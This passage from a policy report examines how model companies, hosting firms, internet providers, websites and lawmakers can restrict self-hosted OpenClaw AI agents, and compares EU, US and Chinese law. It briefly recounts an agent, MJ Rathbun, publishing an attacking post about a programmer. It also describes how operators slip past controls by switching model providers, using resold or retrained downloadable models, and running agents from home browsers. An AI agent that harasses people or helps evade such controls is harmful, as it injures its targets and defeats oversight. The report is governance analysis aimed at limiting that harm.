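The best-known restrictions that model companies placed on OpenClaw in 2026 had more to do with cost than with harm. Consumer subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, on the assumption that most people will use the model for a limited part of the day. OpenClaw's default check every 30 minutes alone makes 48 calls a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month. Suppose each call sends 20,000 tokens (word fragments) and the company would otherwise charge $3 per million. Both numbers are invented. The checks would then cost

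1,440 × 20,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $86.40

a month before the agent did any real work, compared with about $20 for a typical subscription.

In February Google cut some subscribers off from Antigravity, its coding tool, after they used it to power OpenClaw. Google complained that such use was degrading the service for others. In April Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their plan's allowance for outside tools such as OpenClaw, saying it had not designed the plans for such use. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for the usage separately. OpenAI, which had hired OpenClaw's creator, let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions with OpenClaw.

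These decisions show that a model company can very quickly make a popular agent more expensive to run. They are a poor way to reduce harm, though, because the extra cost depends on how much the agent is used, whether or not the use is harmful. A hobbyist whose assistant works all day might have to give it up, while someone who wants a single defamatory article would pay very little.

### Switching providers and running a local model

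Switching between model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, hides the most from each provider when they handle separate tasks. Switching mid-task hides much less, because the software normally sends the earlier conversation with each new request, so the second provider would receive much of what the first had seen.

If a model company closes an operator's account, the operator can switch the agent to another company's model. The agent's memories and personality remain on the operator's disk. An operator can also buy access through a reseller that offers many companies' models under one account. The reseller is then the model company's customer, and the model company may not know who the operator is.

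A company that lets people download its model gives up all control over those copies. It can't withdraw them, and anyone with the necessary skill can retrain one to refuse less. The best downloadable models are now only months behind the best commercial ones. The largest need several expensive processors, so most users rent access from a hosting company, which could refuse to serve them. But many hosting companies can offer the same model, because its files are public.

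Smaller models that run on a good home computer are weaker at long, complicated tasks, but they can still write a blog post like MJ Rathbun's. Control through model companies is therefore likely to matter most for harm that requires the best models, such as finding new security flaws, and least for harassment.

### Suspending a rented server

A hosting firm can stop an agent more completely than a model company can, because it controls the machine the agent runs on. It can disconnect the server or switch it off, and keep a copy of the disk if the police ask for one. Its billing records may identify the operator. Hosting firms could also act against the many exposed agents on rented servers, which home internet providers never see.

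A hosting firm usually learns of a problem from a complaint or from unusual traffic. It could inspect a customer's disk, but customers rent servers on the understanding that it won't do so routinely. As with an internet provider, a complaint helps only if the victim knows the server's address.

An operator who loses a server can rent another. With a backup of the agent's files, they could probably have the agent running again within an hour. After a hijacking, they would need to clean those files first.

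### What happened when hosts removed command servers

Hosting firms have long experience with botnet command servers, the machines from which criminals control infected computers. The best-known case is McColo, a California hosting company whose customers ran several large spam botnets, including Srizbi. Two internet carriers disconnected McColo in November 2008, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately. Spam returned to roughly its earlier level within months.

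McColo's case was typical in this respect. Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, examined a decade of spam sent to a single trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. It received more than 127 billion messages. The researchers matched the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries and calculated what they called each provider's wickedness:

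W = A / C

where A is the number of addresses sending spam and C is the number of customers. Across all providers together, W ranged from 0.00091% to 0.33%, but individual providers varied far more. At one in Pakistan, it rose more than 800-fold in a single week in April 2011. With swings that large, a drop in spam after a takedown could easily be a coincidence, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of takedowns from the usual variation.

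They found that most takedowns reduced spam briefly and only a few had a lasting effect. Even when a takedown reduced spam globally, spam from particular countries or regions often increased afterward. The trap may have attracted only a few unsophisticated gangs, and from mid-2012 its data diverged from those of Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spam and other online abuse. Still, the general pattern fits what Spamhaus has seen more recently with command servers.

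Spamhaus reported in *Botnet Spotlight* (Arnold, 2026) that active command servers declined sharply at several major hosting companies in the second half of 2025, including by 76% at Huawei, 43% at Amazon and 41% at Google. At Alibaba and Tencent, active servers fell by 46% and 54%, but newly observed ones rose by 16% and 14%. Both companies were apparently removing command servers faster but not preventing criminals from renting new ones.

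Arnold expected the criminals to move elsewhere, and the number of command servers at Contabo, DigitalOcean and ColoCrossing had already increased significantly. Arrests sometimes achieve more. The arrest of the alleged developer of VenomRAT, a remote-control program, seemed likely to cause a lasting decline, but another malware family, Latrodectus, came back after police action.

Taking down a command server can disable thousands of infected machines at once because they all depend on it. Ordinary self-hosted agents don't share a server like this. When a hosting firm suspends an agent, it stops only that one, or perhaps a few belonging to the same operator, so even the short-lived gains from botnet takedowns would be hard to repeat.

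### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, knowingly rent servers to criminals and advertise that they ignore complaints and court orders. An operator who wanted to keep a harmful agent online could use such a company, and internet providers might then consider blocking the company's whole network.

CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, warns against carelessly blocking whole networks in guidance it wrote with other American agencies and partners in five other countries. Bulletproof hosts often rent space from legitimate companies, so blocking a whole network also cuts off those companies' other customers. The block may not stop the criminals for long either, because a bulletproof host can get a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there.

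The agencies recommend keeping a list of addresses that are very likely to be malicious and deciding in each case whether to block a single address, a range or a network. Providers should record the reason for every block, review the list regularly and give people a quick way to challenge mistakes. Italy's football blocks initially had no quick way to challenge them.

CISA and its partners also want internet providers to verify customers' identities before leasing them infrastructure. They suggest asking for proof of identity, a one-cent payment from a bank account, and a code sent from the customer's own email address or phone. The last check works because bulletproof hosts often use contact details that can receive messages but not send them. These checks would make it easier to trace the operator of a harmful agent on a rented server, but they would also end anonymous hosting for people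 with good reasons to want it. They don't apply to agents run on a laptop at home.

### Websites that refuse agents

A website can act on behavior it observes directly. It can delete a post, limit how often an account may publish, or close the account without knowing whether a person or an agent was responsible. But it usually acts only after the harm has begun, and a banned operator can open another account.

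Many websites went further in 2026 and refused agents in general. For years, site owners had mainly used robots.txt, a public file in which they ask named crawlers to stay away. Amazon used it against several of OpenAI's crawlers, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file is not legally binding and that crawlers can ignore it. Sites and their security companies therefore also look for signs of automation, such as IP addresses with a bad reputation or inhumanly fast clicking, and set puzzles meant to stop machines.

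By October, users of agents from Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Instinct were reporting blocks at major sites. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a report from The Verge that Delta Air Lines was blocking agents from booking tickets and that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab were keeping them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Yelp allowed only agents that paid for its data. Some users also lost access to Cars.com and Amtrak without a public explanation. Other companies saw agents as a source of sales. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Meta's agent shop on their sites, and Shopify opened its network of shops to agents.

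A site's security systems may also block an agent because they mistake it for a scraper, a program that copies content in bulk (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*). The same measures can affect others who use automation lawfully. EFF, an American digital-rights group, gives the examples of journalists, researchers looking for discrimination and the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages.

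### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Amazon has gone furthest in trying to keep other companies' shopping agents out. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop from a user's account. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an agent and that Perplexity refused to stop when asked. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

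On 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found strong evidence of a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

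On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. The court treated the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and held that the person accessing Amazon was the customer, using their own computer. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of agents criminals.

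The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and did not rule out other claims against Perplexity. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In September it rejected a further attempt by Amazon to have the agent barred, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continued because the August ruling had sent it back to the lower court.

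The reasoning seems to fit OpenClaw even better than Comet, since the operator runs the whole agent, but it also puts more of the responsibility on the operator. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's analysis, asked whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead.

Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, on 20 September. Muse had launched in the United States earlier that month and reached 730,000 downloads in five days. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself when buying things and that it could see customers' account pages and purchase history.

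Each user's copy of Muse runs in its own virtual machine, and a second agent reviews purchases and keeps Muse from directly accessing card numbers and passwords (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*). Meta's precautions protect the user, but they didn't address Amazon's complaint that it couldn't tell when Muse was in a customer's account.

Amazon could not use robots.txt against Meta's Muse agent because the agent gave no name that the file could list (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Amazon relied on its terms of service instead. According to ConductAtlas, the terms require agents to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human and forbid them to get around any measure meant to block them.

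Amazon has not publicly explained how it recognized Muse, but agents that run on a large company's servers tend to be easier to spot because many users' requests come from the same networks. A self-hosted agent can work from the operator's home connection, in a browser where the operator is already logged in. For this reason, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, name OpenClaw as a fast and efficient way around websites' controls. General blocks on agents may therefore mostly affect hosted agents, which a company can already switch off.

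Platforms can still threaten the account holder. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, the head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban users who experimented with the kind of automated access OpenClaw provides. The threat of a ban seriously deters people who have spent years building up an account, but has little effect on those with new accounts.

### How an agent can identify itself

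Programs have traditionally identified themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string, which any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth replaces this with a digital signature like those app developers use. The agent's developer or operator publishes a public key at a web address. For each request, the agent's software uses the matching private key to sign a short text containing the website's name, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.

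The website, or a security company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A copied signature does not work at another site because the site name would not match, and it soon expires. According to Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet*, site owners can then decide which bots to admit without guessing. Cloudflare sells protection against unwanted bots, so it would benefit if many sites adopted the system.

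The signature proves only that someone with the private key sent the request. It doesn't give the operator's name or show that the agent will behave well. It also doesn't distinguish between a hosted agent's users, so a site that blocked the key because of one abusive user would block all the others.

*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes Cloudflare's Hashed User ID as a way for sites to act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash can give the site a consistent code for each user without revealing who the user is. This depends on the agent company assigning the codes honestly. The operator of a self-hosted agent would assign their own code and could choose a new one after every ban.

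Anyone can create a new cryptographic key pair in a second, so a site has little reason to trust a key it has never seen. If sites admitted only familiar keys, honest hobbyists would face much the same problem as small developers whose unsigned programs trigger SmartScreen warnings.

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, might help websites. A site that already knows a customer, for example from past purchases, gives that person's agent an anonymous token. The agent can show it to another site as evidence that a real customer is behind the request. This could work for a self-hosted agent too. But the token is designed not to reveal the customer, so it would not help a victim find the agent's operator, and a harasser with an ordinary shopping history could presumably get one.

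A new coalition also plans to bring agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, although Rijo notes that its members are unnamed. Even a universal standard would not force unwilling operators to use it. An agent that does not sign its requests and works through an ordinary browser looks much like a person. A website could reliably exclude it only by demanding proof from every visitor, including people who have never used an agent.

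### The control points compared

The table assumes an operator who wants to keep the agent running, not one whose agent has been hijacked.

| Control point | What it sees | How precisely it can act | How an operator can avoid it | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Addresses, timing and volume; not encrypted content | One destination, or a household's whole connection | With a VPN to hide destinations, or a mobile connection during quarantine | Everyone in the household |
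| Resolver | The names a customer looks up | One name | By switching resolver | Its other users who need that name |
| Domain registrar or registry | Who registered the name, and complaints | One domain with everything under it | With a new name or a numeric address | Every site and email address under the domain |
| Browser maker | Addresses it checks; extensions in its store | One page, site or extension | By ignoring the warning or using a tool that doesn't check | Owners of wrongly flagged sites |
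| App store or operating-system maker | The app and its developer | One app, or all of a developer's apps | Easily on a desktop or server; with more effort on a phone | Everyone who uses the app |
| Package or skill registry | The component's full contents | One version of a component | By getting the component elsewhere or having the agent write it | Honest publishers and users, if the verdict is wrong |
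| Model company | Prompts and answers | One answer or one account | By switching companies or using a downloadable model | People whose messages appear in prompts |
| Hosting firm | The customer, the traffic and potentially the disk | One server | By moving to another host or a home computer | Anyone else who relies on that server |
| Website or platform | Actions on its own site and the account behind them | One post or account | With a new account, or by acting on another site | Few people if it acts on conduct; many lawful users if it blocks all automation |

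The platform is best placed to stop harassment on a public site. It can see the harassment and remove it without cutting off anything else, whichever model or host the operator uses. The hosting firm or internet provider is better placed to stop an agent that attacks other computers, because the attack shows up in its traffic and may not involve a platform. A model company might stop either kind of harm earlier, but only while the operator remains its customer.

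## What the law requires, permits and forbids intermediaries to do

A platform may be able to remove an agent's abusive post without being legally required to. Hosts in the European Union must deal with reports of illegal content, while American federal law requires much less of them. Neither system requires intermediaries to search for harmful agents, and both leave companies considerable freedom to act on their own initiative. Internet providers in the EU have the least freedom, because they generally can't block traffic without a legal or technical reason. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules before OpenClaw existed, so how they apply to agents is partly a matter of interpretation.

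### What intermediaries must do

#### Reports of illegal content in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied to intermediaries of every size since February 2024. Their duties depend mainly on whether they pass on, store or publish other people's information.

| Class | Examples | Main duties concerning illegal content |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Internet providers, resolvers, domain registries and registrars, VPN companies | Respond to orders from courts and authorities |
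| Hosting | Companies that rent out servers or store files | The same, and decide on notices from the public |
| Online platform | App stores, GitHub, probably ClawHub | The same, and handle complaints and suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content |

Small companies are exempt from the extra duties placed on platforms. A browser is software on the user's own device and probably doesn't belong to any class. The *Digital Services Act* lists the procedure for public notices among the duties of hosts, so an internet provider or resolver doesn't have to run one.

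Illegal content means any information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or because of an activity it relates to. The act creates no new offenses, so some other law has to make the content illegal. A fake OpenClaw download page that installs a password stealer would be illegal content, but the genuine download page would not be, as long as distributing OpenClaw is legal.

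Suppose an agent published a post attacking a programmer in Germany, as MJ Rathbun did to Scott Shambaugh. The programmer could send GitHub a notice with the post's exact URL, the reasons it is unlawful, their name and email address, and a statement that they believe the notice is accurate. GitHub would have to consider the notice carefully, decide in good time and tell the programmer the outcome. If it removed the post, it would normally have to explain the removal to the account holder.

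GitHub would not necessarily have to remove the post. A host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly. A notice creates that knowledge only if a careful host could tell from it that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. An accusation of gatekeeping is mostly opinion, which is usually lawful. Invented facts about a named person could be defamatory, but GitHub might have no way of knowing that the agent had invented them.

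Courts and authorities can also order any of these companies to act against specific illegal content or to hand over information about a user. That power comes from other EU and national laws, and the act requires the company to report back on what it did. An order for billing or login records could help the victim of an anonymous agent more than an order to remove content, because the records might lead to the operator.

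#### Software makers and open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law in force since December 2024, applies to companies that make software and connected devices for the EU market. They will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and in most cases supply security updates for at least five years. They will also have to limit how much their products can reduce the availability of other people's services. This last requirement would cover an agent that helps flood a service with traffic, but not one that insults someone.

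Most of these requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report attacks started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours.

The full duties apply only to software that someone supplies as part of a commercial activity. An organization that gives free software lasting support, without selling it, can instead be an open-source steward if the software is intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with authorities, who can't fine them. They must also report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development.

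The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward, since businesses build on its software. A company that sold an OpenClaw-based product in the EU would probably be a manufacturer, with all the duties that involves. In China, the AI developer MiniMax launched an OpenClaw-based product, MaxClaw, in February, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). A manufacturer would have trouble defending OpenClaw's current default of leaving sandboxing off.

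This law requires much less of package registries. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, merely hosting software in an open repository or package manager does not count as supplying it to the market. npm and ClawHub therefore don't take on a distributor's duties just by storing other people's code. A store that supplies software commercially might take on those duties, which include checking that each product carries the required conformity mark.

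#### Limited duties in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what other people publish through them. GitHub would have had no federal duty to remove the attack on Shambaugh, even if he had reported it and shown it to be false. He could still have sued whoever was responsible for the post, possibly the operator. Section 230 may not protect a model company whose model wrote the text, because the law covers only information that somebody else provided. Courts have had little chance to consider this question.

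Congress has made some exceptions. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not apply to internet providers.

Copyright law, another exception, produced the closest American equivalent to a duty to disconnect customers. Music companies sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but on 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement because it had neither induced infringement nor provided a service tailored to it.

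*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the Court's reasoning. A company contributes to infringement only if it intends customers to infringe. A court can infer that intent if the company promotes infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did, or if its product has no substantial lawful use. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox, an internet provider, had not promoted illegal ones. Cox's knowledge that particular customers would probably infringe again was not enough to establish intent.

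Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had ruled out other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting, without meaningful explanation. She also warned that providers would now have little reason to follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields them from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. The majority answered that the shield is only a defense and doesn't require providers to disconnect customers.

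The Cox ruling concerns copyright, so it doesn't settle whether a provider could be liable for an agent's attacks on other computers. But the Supreme Court took a similar approach in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), when it rejected a claim that social networks had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their ordinary services. An American provider that hears about a customer's harmful agent and does nothing therefore probably faces little legal risk, unless it promoted the harmful use or a court has ordered it to act.

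### What intermediaries may do

American law also protects companies that choose to filter. Under Section 230(c)(2), a service is not liable for good-faith restrictions on material that it considers harassing, excessively violent or "otherwise objectionable". A second part protects companies that give others the technical means to restrict such material, and has no explicit good-faith requirement. Covered services include internet providers.

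In Zango v. Kaspersky (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states applied this protection to security software. Zango offered free games and videos to people who installed a program that showed them ads. Kaspersky's software blocked the program, and Zango sued. The court ruled for Kaspersky because its software gave users a way to filter out material the company considered objectionable. A browser maker could use the same argument if the owner of a fake OpenClaw site sued over a warning. One of the judges, Raymond Fisher, worried that companies could abuse such broad protection, for example by making a browser that secretly hid websites favorable to their competitors.

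In Enigma v. Malwarebytes (2019), the same court considered a dispute between two competing sellers of security software. Malwarebytes had changed its criteria in 2016 and begun flagging Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted, which Enigma alleged was an attempt to take its customers. The court held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a company objects to because it benefits a competitor. Congress had wanted to encourage better filtering tools and give users more control over what they see, and the court reasoned that a filter maker that suppressed its rivals' products would defeat both aims.

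The ruling allowed Enigma's claims to go ahead but did not establish that Malwarebytes had broken the law. In 2023 the court added that a security company can be making a factual claim when it calls a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat", and that the competitor can challenge such a claim as false advertising.

These cases matter because several companies that could block OpenClaw sell their own agents. If Google put a Safe Browsing warning on openclaw.ai, OpenClaw's developers could argue that Google was protecting its own products. A non-profit might struggle, however, to prove that it had lost business. Google would face much less risk if it blocked only malicious copies, or if it applied the same published criteria to its own agents. An internet provider that sells no agent would be harder to accuse of suppressing a rival.

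Under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, intermediaries don't lose their protection from liability just because they voluntarily look for illegal content. They must still describe their restrictions in their terms of service and apply them fairly.

Websites can also go to court over automated traffic. Pattison and colleagues describe two American cases under the law of trespass, which can apply when someone interferes with someone else's computers. eBay won a court order against a company whose crawler produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Intel lost its case against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees because he had not damaged or impaired its servers. A single self-hosted agent would rarely burden a website enough to support such a claim.

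### What the law forbids or limits

#### General monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what people send or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. A member state therefore could not order every internet provider to watch its customers' traffic for harmful agents. In 2011, under an earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar demand from the Belgian rights society SABAM, which wanted the internet provider Scarlet to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at Scarlet's expense. An order against one malicious site or one agent's account remains possible because it is specific.

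A provider that monitored everyone on its own initiative would not breach Article 8, but it would probably break separate EU confidentiality rules if it read customers' communications without their consent.

#### Blocking by internet providers in the EU

According to the European Commission's *Open internet*, the Open Internet Regulation, which has applied since 2016, forbids internet providers to block, slow down or discriminate against traffic. They may do so only to comply with a legal obligation, protect the integrity of the network or manage exceptional and temporary congestion. The first exception allows Italian providers to carry out the football blocks. A provider that wants to quarantine a customer has to rely on the second.

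That exception is broader than the Commission's short description suggests. *Guideline on assessing security measures* (2018), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the network, the services that use it and customers' own equipment. But *Article 3 Safeguarding of open internet access* lets a provider interfere only "as necessary, and only for as long as necessary", so the provider can't keep a customer in quarantine after the threat has gone, or use quarantine where a milder measure would work.

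Guidelines from BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, let providers monitor continuously for security threats but intervene only when they detect a concrete one, such as a flood attack or the spread of malware. National regulators have to take these guidelines into account. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed moving the present regulation's rules into a new Digital Networks Act. The regulation applies until such a law takes effect.

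#### App stores in the EU

The Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to let people in the EU install apps and app stores from outside the companies' own stores. The companies can still take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the device or its operating system. They could use this exception against a malicious imitation of OpenClaw's phone app, but it would be a weak basis for keeping the genuine app out of every other store.

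#### American net neutrality

The United States no longer has federal rules against internet providers blocking traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restored them in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down on 2 January 2025. It held that internet access is an "information service", which the FCC can't regulate as it regulates telephone companies. A provider could still face action for deceiving customers if it promised not to block traffic and then did. Wiretap law also limits how far providers can inspect the content of customers' communications.

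States can also make their own rules. California forbids internet providers to block lawful content, applications, services or non-harmful devices, except for reasonable network management. A provider could defend quarantining an infected computer under that exception much more easily than banning agents in general.

### What governments have done about OpenClaw

Most government measures on OpenClaw have been advice to operators or restrictions on public employees, and China has gone furthest. Its industry ministry warned on 5 February that a badly configured OpenClaw could pose serious security risks, according to the Korean outlet Bizhankook. On 10 March the country's computer emergency team called the default settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*).

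Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw the same month. Some notices barred employees from installing it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star and based on anonymous sources. Other notices only required prior approval. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. China's central bank separately warned about AI in the financial sector, according to *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* in Tom's Hardware.

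These restrictions were not a general ban, and several Chinese cities were offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026), from the American think tank CFR, cites a count of 85,000 active copies in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States.

Chinese guidelines of 22 March made recommendations, not binding rules, for one kind of intermediary, cloud providers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the emergency team and an industry association called on these providers to assess security, strengthen the basic protection of their servers and build in safeguards. Addressing cloud providers was sensible because Chinese cloud companies host many of the exposed agents.

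In May three Chinese authorities published a broader policy on agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), sensitive sectors will face filing requirements, testing and product recalls, while everyday uses such as office work will depend more on self-assessment and platforms' own rules. The authorities also plan to guide the platforms that distribute agents toward fair rules, and to explore registration platforms that would give agents digital identities. App stores and skill registries could eventually come under such a system, but the policy does not specifically require them to block anything.

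China may follow this with a binding rule. In July, MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported that the country had approved work on a mandatory national standard. Its standards committee had also drafted a security guide on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, and consultation on the guide closed on 12 August. *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulatory database, lists internet and telecoms services among the activities the guide concerns. This classification is the database's own and doesn't show what, if anything, internet providers would have to do.

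Singapore has relied on advice. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), which the country's media and technology regulator published on 14 May, recommends keeping OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data and requiring human approval for irreversible actions. It also advises operators to put the off switch and logging controls where the agent can't change them, and to send the agent's outgoing connections through a proxy that limits and records them. The proxy could inspect requests that an internet provider sees only in encrypted form, but operators choose whether to set one up.

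Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) repeated the main points for individuals and organizations. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026) had already warned users in February.

In South Korea, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told their employees in February not to use OpenClaw at work (Seo, *AI Freely Controls Computers*, 2026), but the government does not appear to have restricted it. The Chinese University of Hong Kong told people not to install OpenClaw on machines connected to the campus network (CUHK, *Beware of agentic AI security risks*, 2026). An employer or university can set such a condition for using its own network, but a public internet provider in the EU would have great difficulty imposing it on its customers.

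None of these measures places a binding duty on internet providers, browser makers, app stores or package registries.

### An exposed agent that has harmed no one

Suppose a scanning organization tells an internet provider that a home customer's OpenClaw gateway accepts connections from anywhere. Nobody has complained about the agent, and there is no sign that an attacker has taken it over. The provider wants to put the customer in a walled garden until the customer closes the gateway.

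No rule described above requires the provider to act. In the EU, the provider is a mere conduit, and an open gateway is not illegal content. In the United States, the Cox ruling suggests that the provider would not be liable just because it knew about the risk and the agent later did harm.

The EU's Open Internet Regulation gives customers the right to use equipment of their choice and to run their own services, which includes opening an agent to the internet to reach it from a phone. An internet provider that wanted to interfere would have to use the regulation's security exception, most plausibly by arguing that it was protecting the customer's own computer. That argument is weak if the agent's gateway requires an access token and has the latest updates. It is much stronger if the gateway requires no token, or if the software has a known flaw that lets attackers run commands.

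The provider would also have to show that quarantine was necessary. In the European study of open resolvers, most customers who received only an email fixed the problem, so a regulator could reasonably expect the provider to send a warning first. If the customer ignored it, the provider could block incoming connections to the gateway and leave the rest of the household's traffic alone. A walled garden that cut off nearly everything would be hard to justify unless that block failed or attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The provider would also need a quick way to check that the customer had closed the gateway, so it could end the restriction.

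The provider's policy would look less like discrimination against a particular application if it covered any program that strangers could control remotely, whether or not it used AI, than if it named OpenClaw. The provider would not need to inspect anyone's traffic, because the scan had already supplied the address.

An American provider would have more freedom if its contract allowed the quarantine. It might also claim protection under Section 230(c)(2), but that provision covers restrictions on objectionable material, and it is unclear whether an open gateway counts as material. In California, the provider would have to defend the quarantine as reasonable network management.

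No court or regulator appears to have decided a case like this, so the table gives only the likely outcomes.

| What the provider knows | Quarantine in the EU | Quarantine in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway is open but requires a token and is up to date | Very hard to justify | No federal ban; doubtful in California |
| The gateway is open with no token, or has a serious known flaw | Possible if a warning and a narrower block fail | No federal ban; probably defensible in California |
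| An attacker controls the agent and is using it to attack other computers | Justified until the customer has cleaned the machine | Allowed, including in California |
| The agent published an insulting article | Not justified on security grounds | No federal ban; hard to defend in California |

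## Whether intermediaries should police self-hosted agents

Apart from hosts in the European Union, few intermediaries have a legal reason to act against a harmful agent until a court orders them to. Lawmakers could give them one by making them liable for harm they could have prevented. Legal scholars debated this kind of liability in the early 2000s over worms and viruses, and much of that debate also applies to agents.

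### The case for a duty

Lichtman and Posner argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004) that internet providers should bear some liability when their customers release or spread malicious code. The law often makes one party pay for another's wrongs, as when an employer pays for a delivery driver's accident. They thought such a rule was worth having when someone else is well placed to detect or prevent the harm, and either the wrongdoer is beyond the law's reach or the parties can't settle responsibility by contract.

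Virus writers are hard to trace and could never pay for damage that runs into the billions. Internet providers control the connection the virus travels through, so they could compare a customer's traffic with its usual pattern, phone the customer about anything odd, and slow or cut a connection that seemed hijacked. Lichtman and Posner admitted that they were not experts in the technology, and they wanted liability to push those who were into working out the best precautions.

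MJ Rathbun's operator was similarly out of reach, since Scott Shambaugh did not know whom to sue. But the argument also depends on whether the provider can prevent the harm without unreasonably burdening everyone else. Lichtman and Posner doubted that a telephone company should have to monitor calling patterns to reduce crank calls, because monitoring would invade people's privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls. An internet provider searching for harassing agents would cause both problems, and most of its alarms would be false because harmful agents are rare. Their reasoning supports a duty to deal with agents that attack other computers much more strongly than a duty to find agents that write cruel blog posts.

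They also thought the case was weaker for customers who spread malware through carelessness, because they are easy to find and can usually pay for their small share of the damage. Many operators of misbehaving agents are probably careless too, but a victim who knows only an account name can't find them. A duty to keep records might therefore help victims more than a duty to block. Lichtman and Posner suggested that providers could store the size and timing of communications but not their content, and that officials would need a court order to see these records. In *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, Rustad and Koenig (2005) proposed giving providers a limited duty to remove or block ongoing wrongs, a duty that could cover much more than malicious code.

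A related argument comes from public health, where authorities may isolate people with a contagious disease because they endanger strangers, without blaming them for being ill. Lichtman and Posner cited an American case in which a doctor had a duty to warn a patient's wife that she might be at risk from the same disease. By this reasoning, a provider that knows about an infected machine should at least tell its owner. The comparison fits a hijacked agent that an attacker is using to reach other machines, but not harassment, because nothing spreads to the victim's computer and there is no agreed cure.

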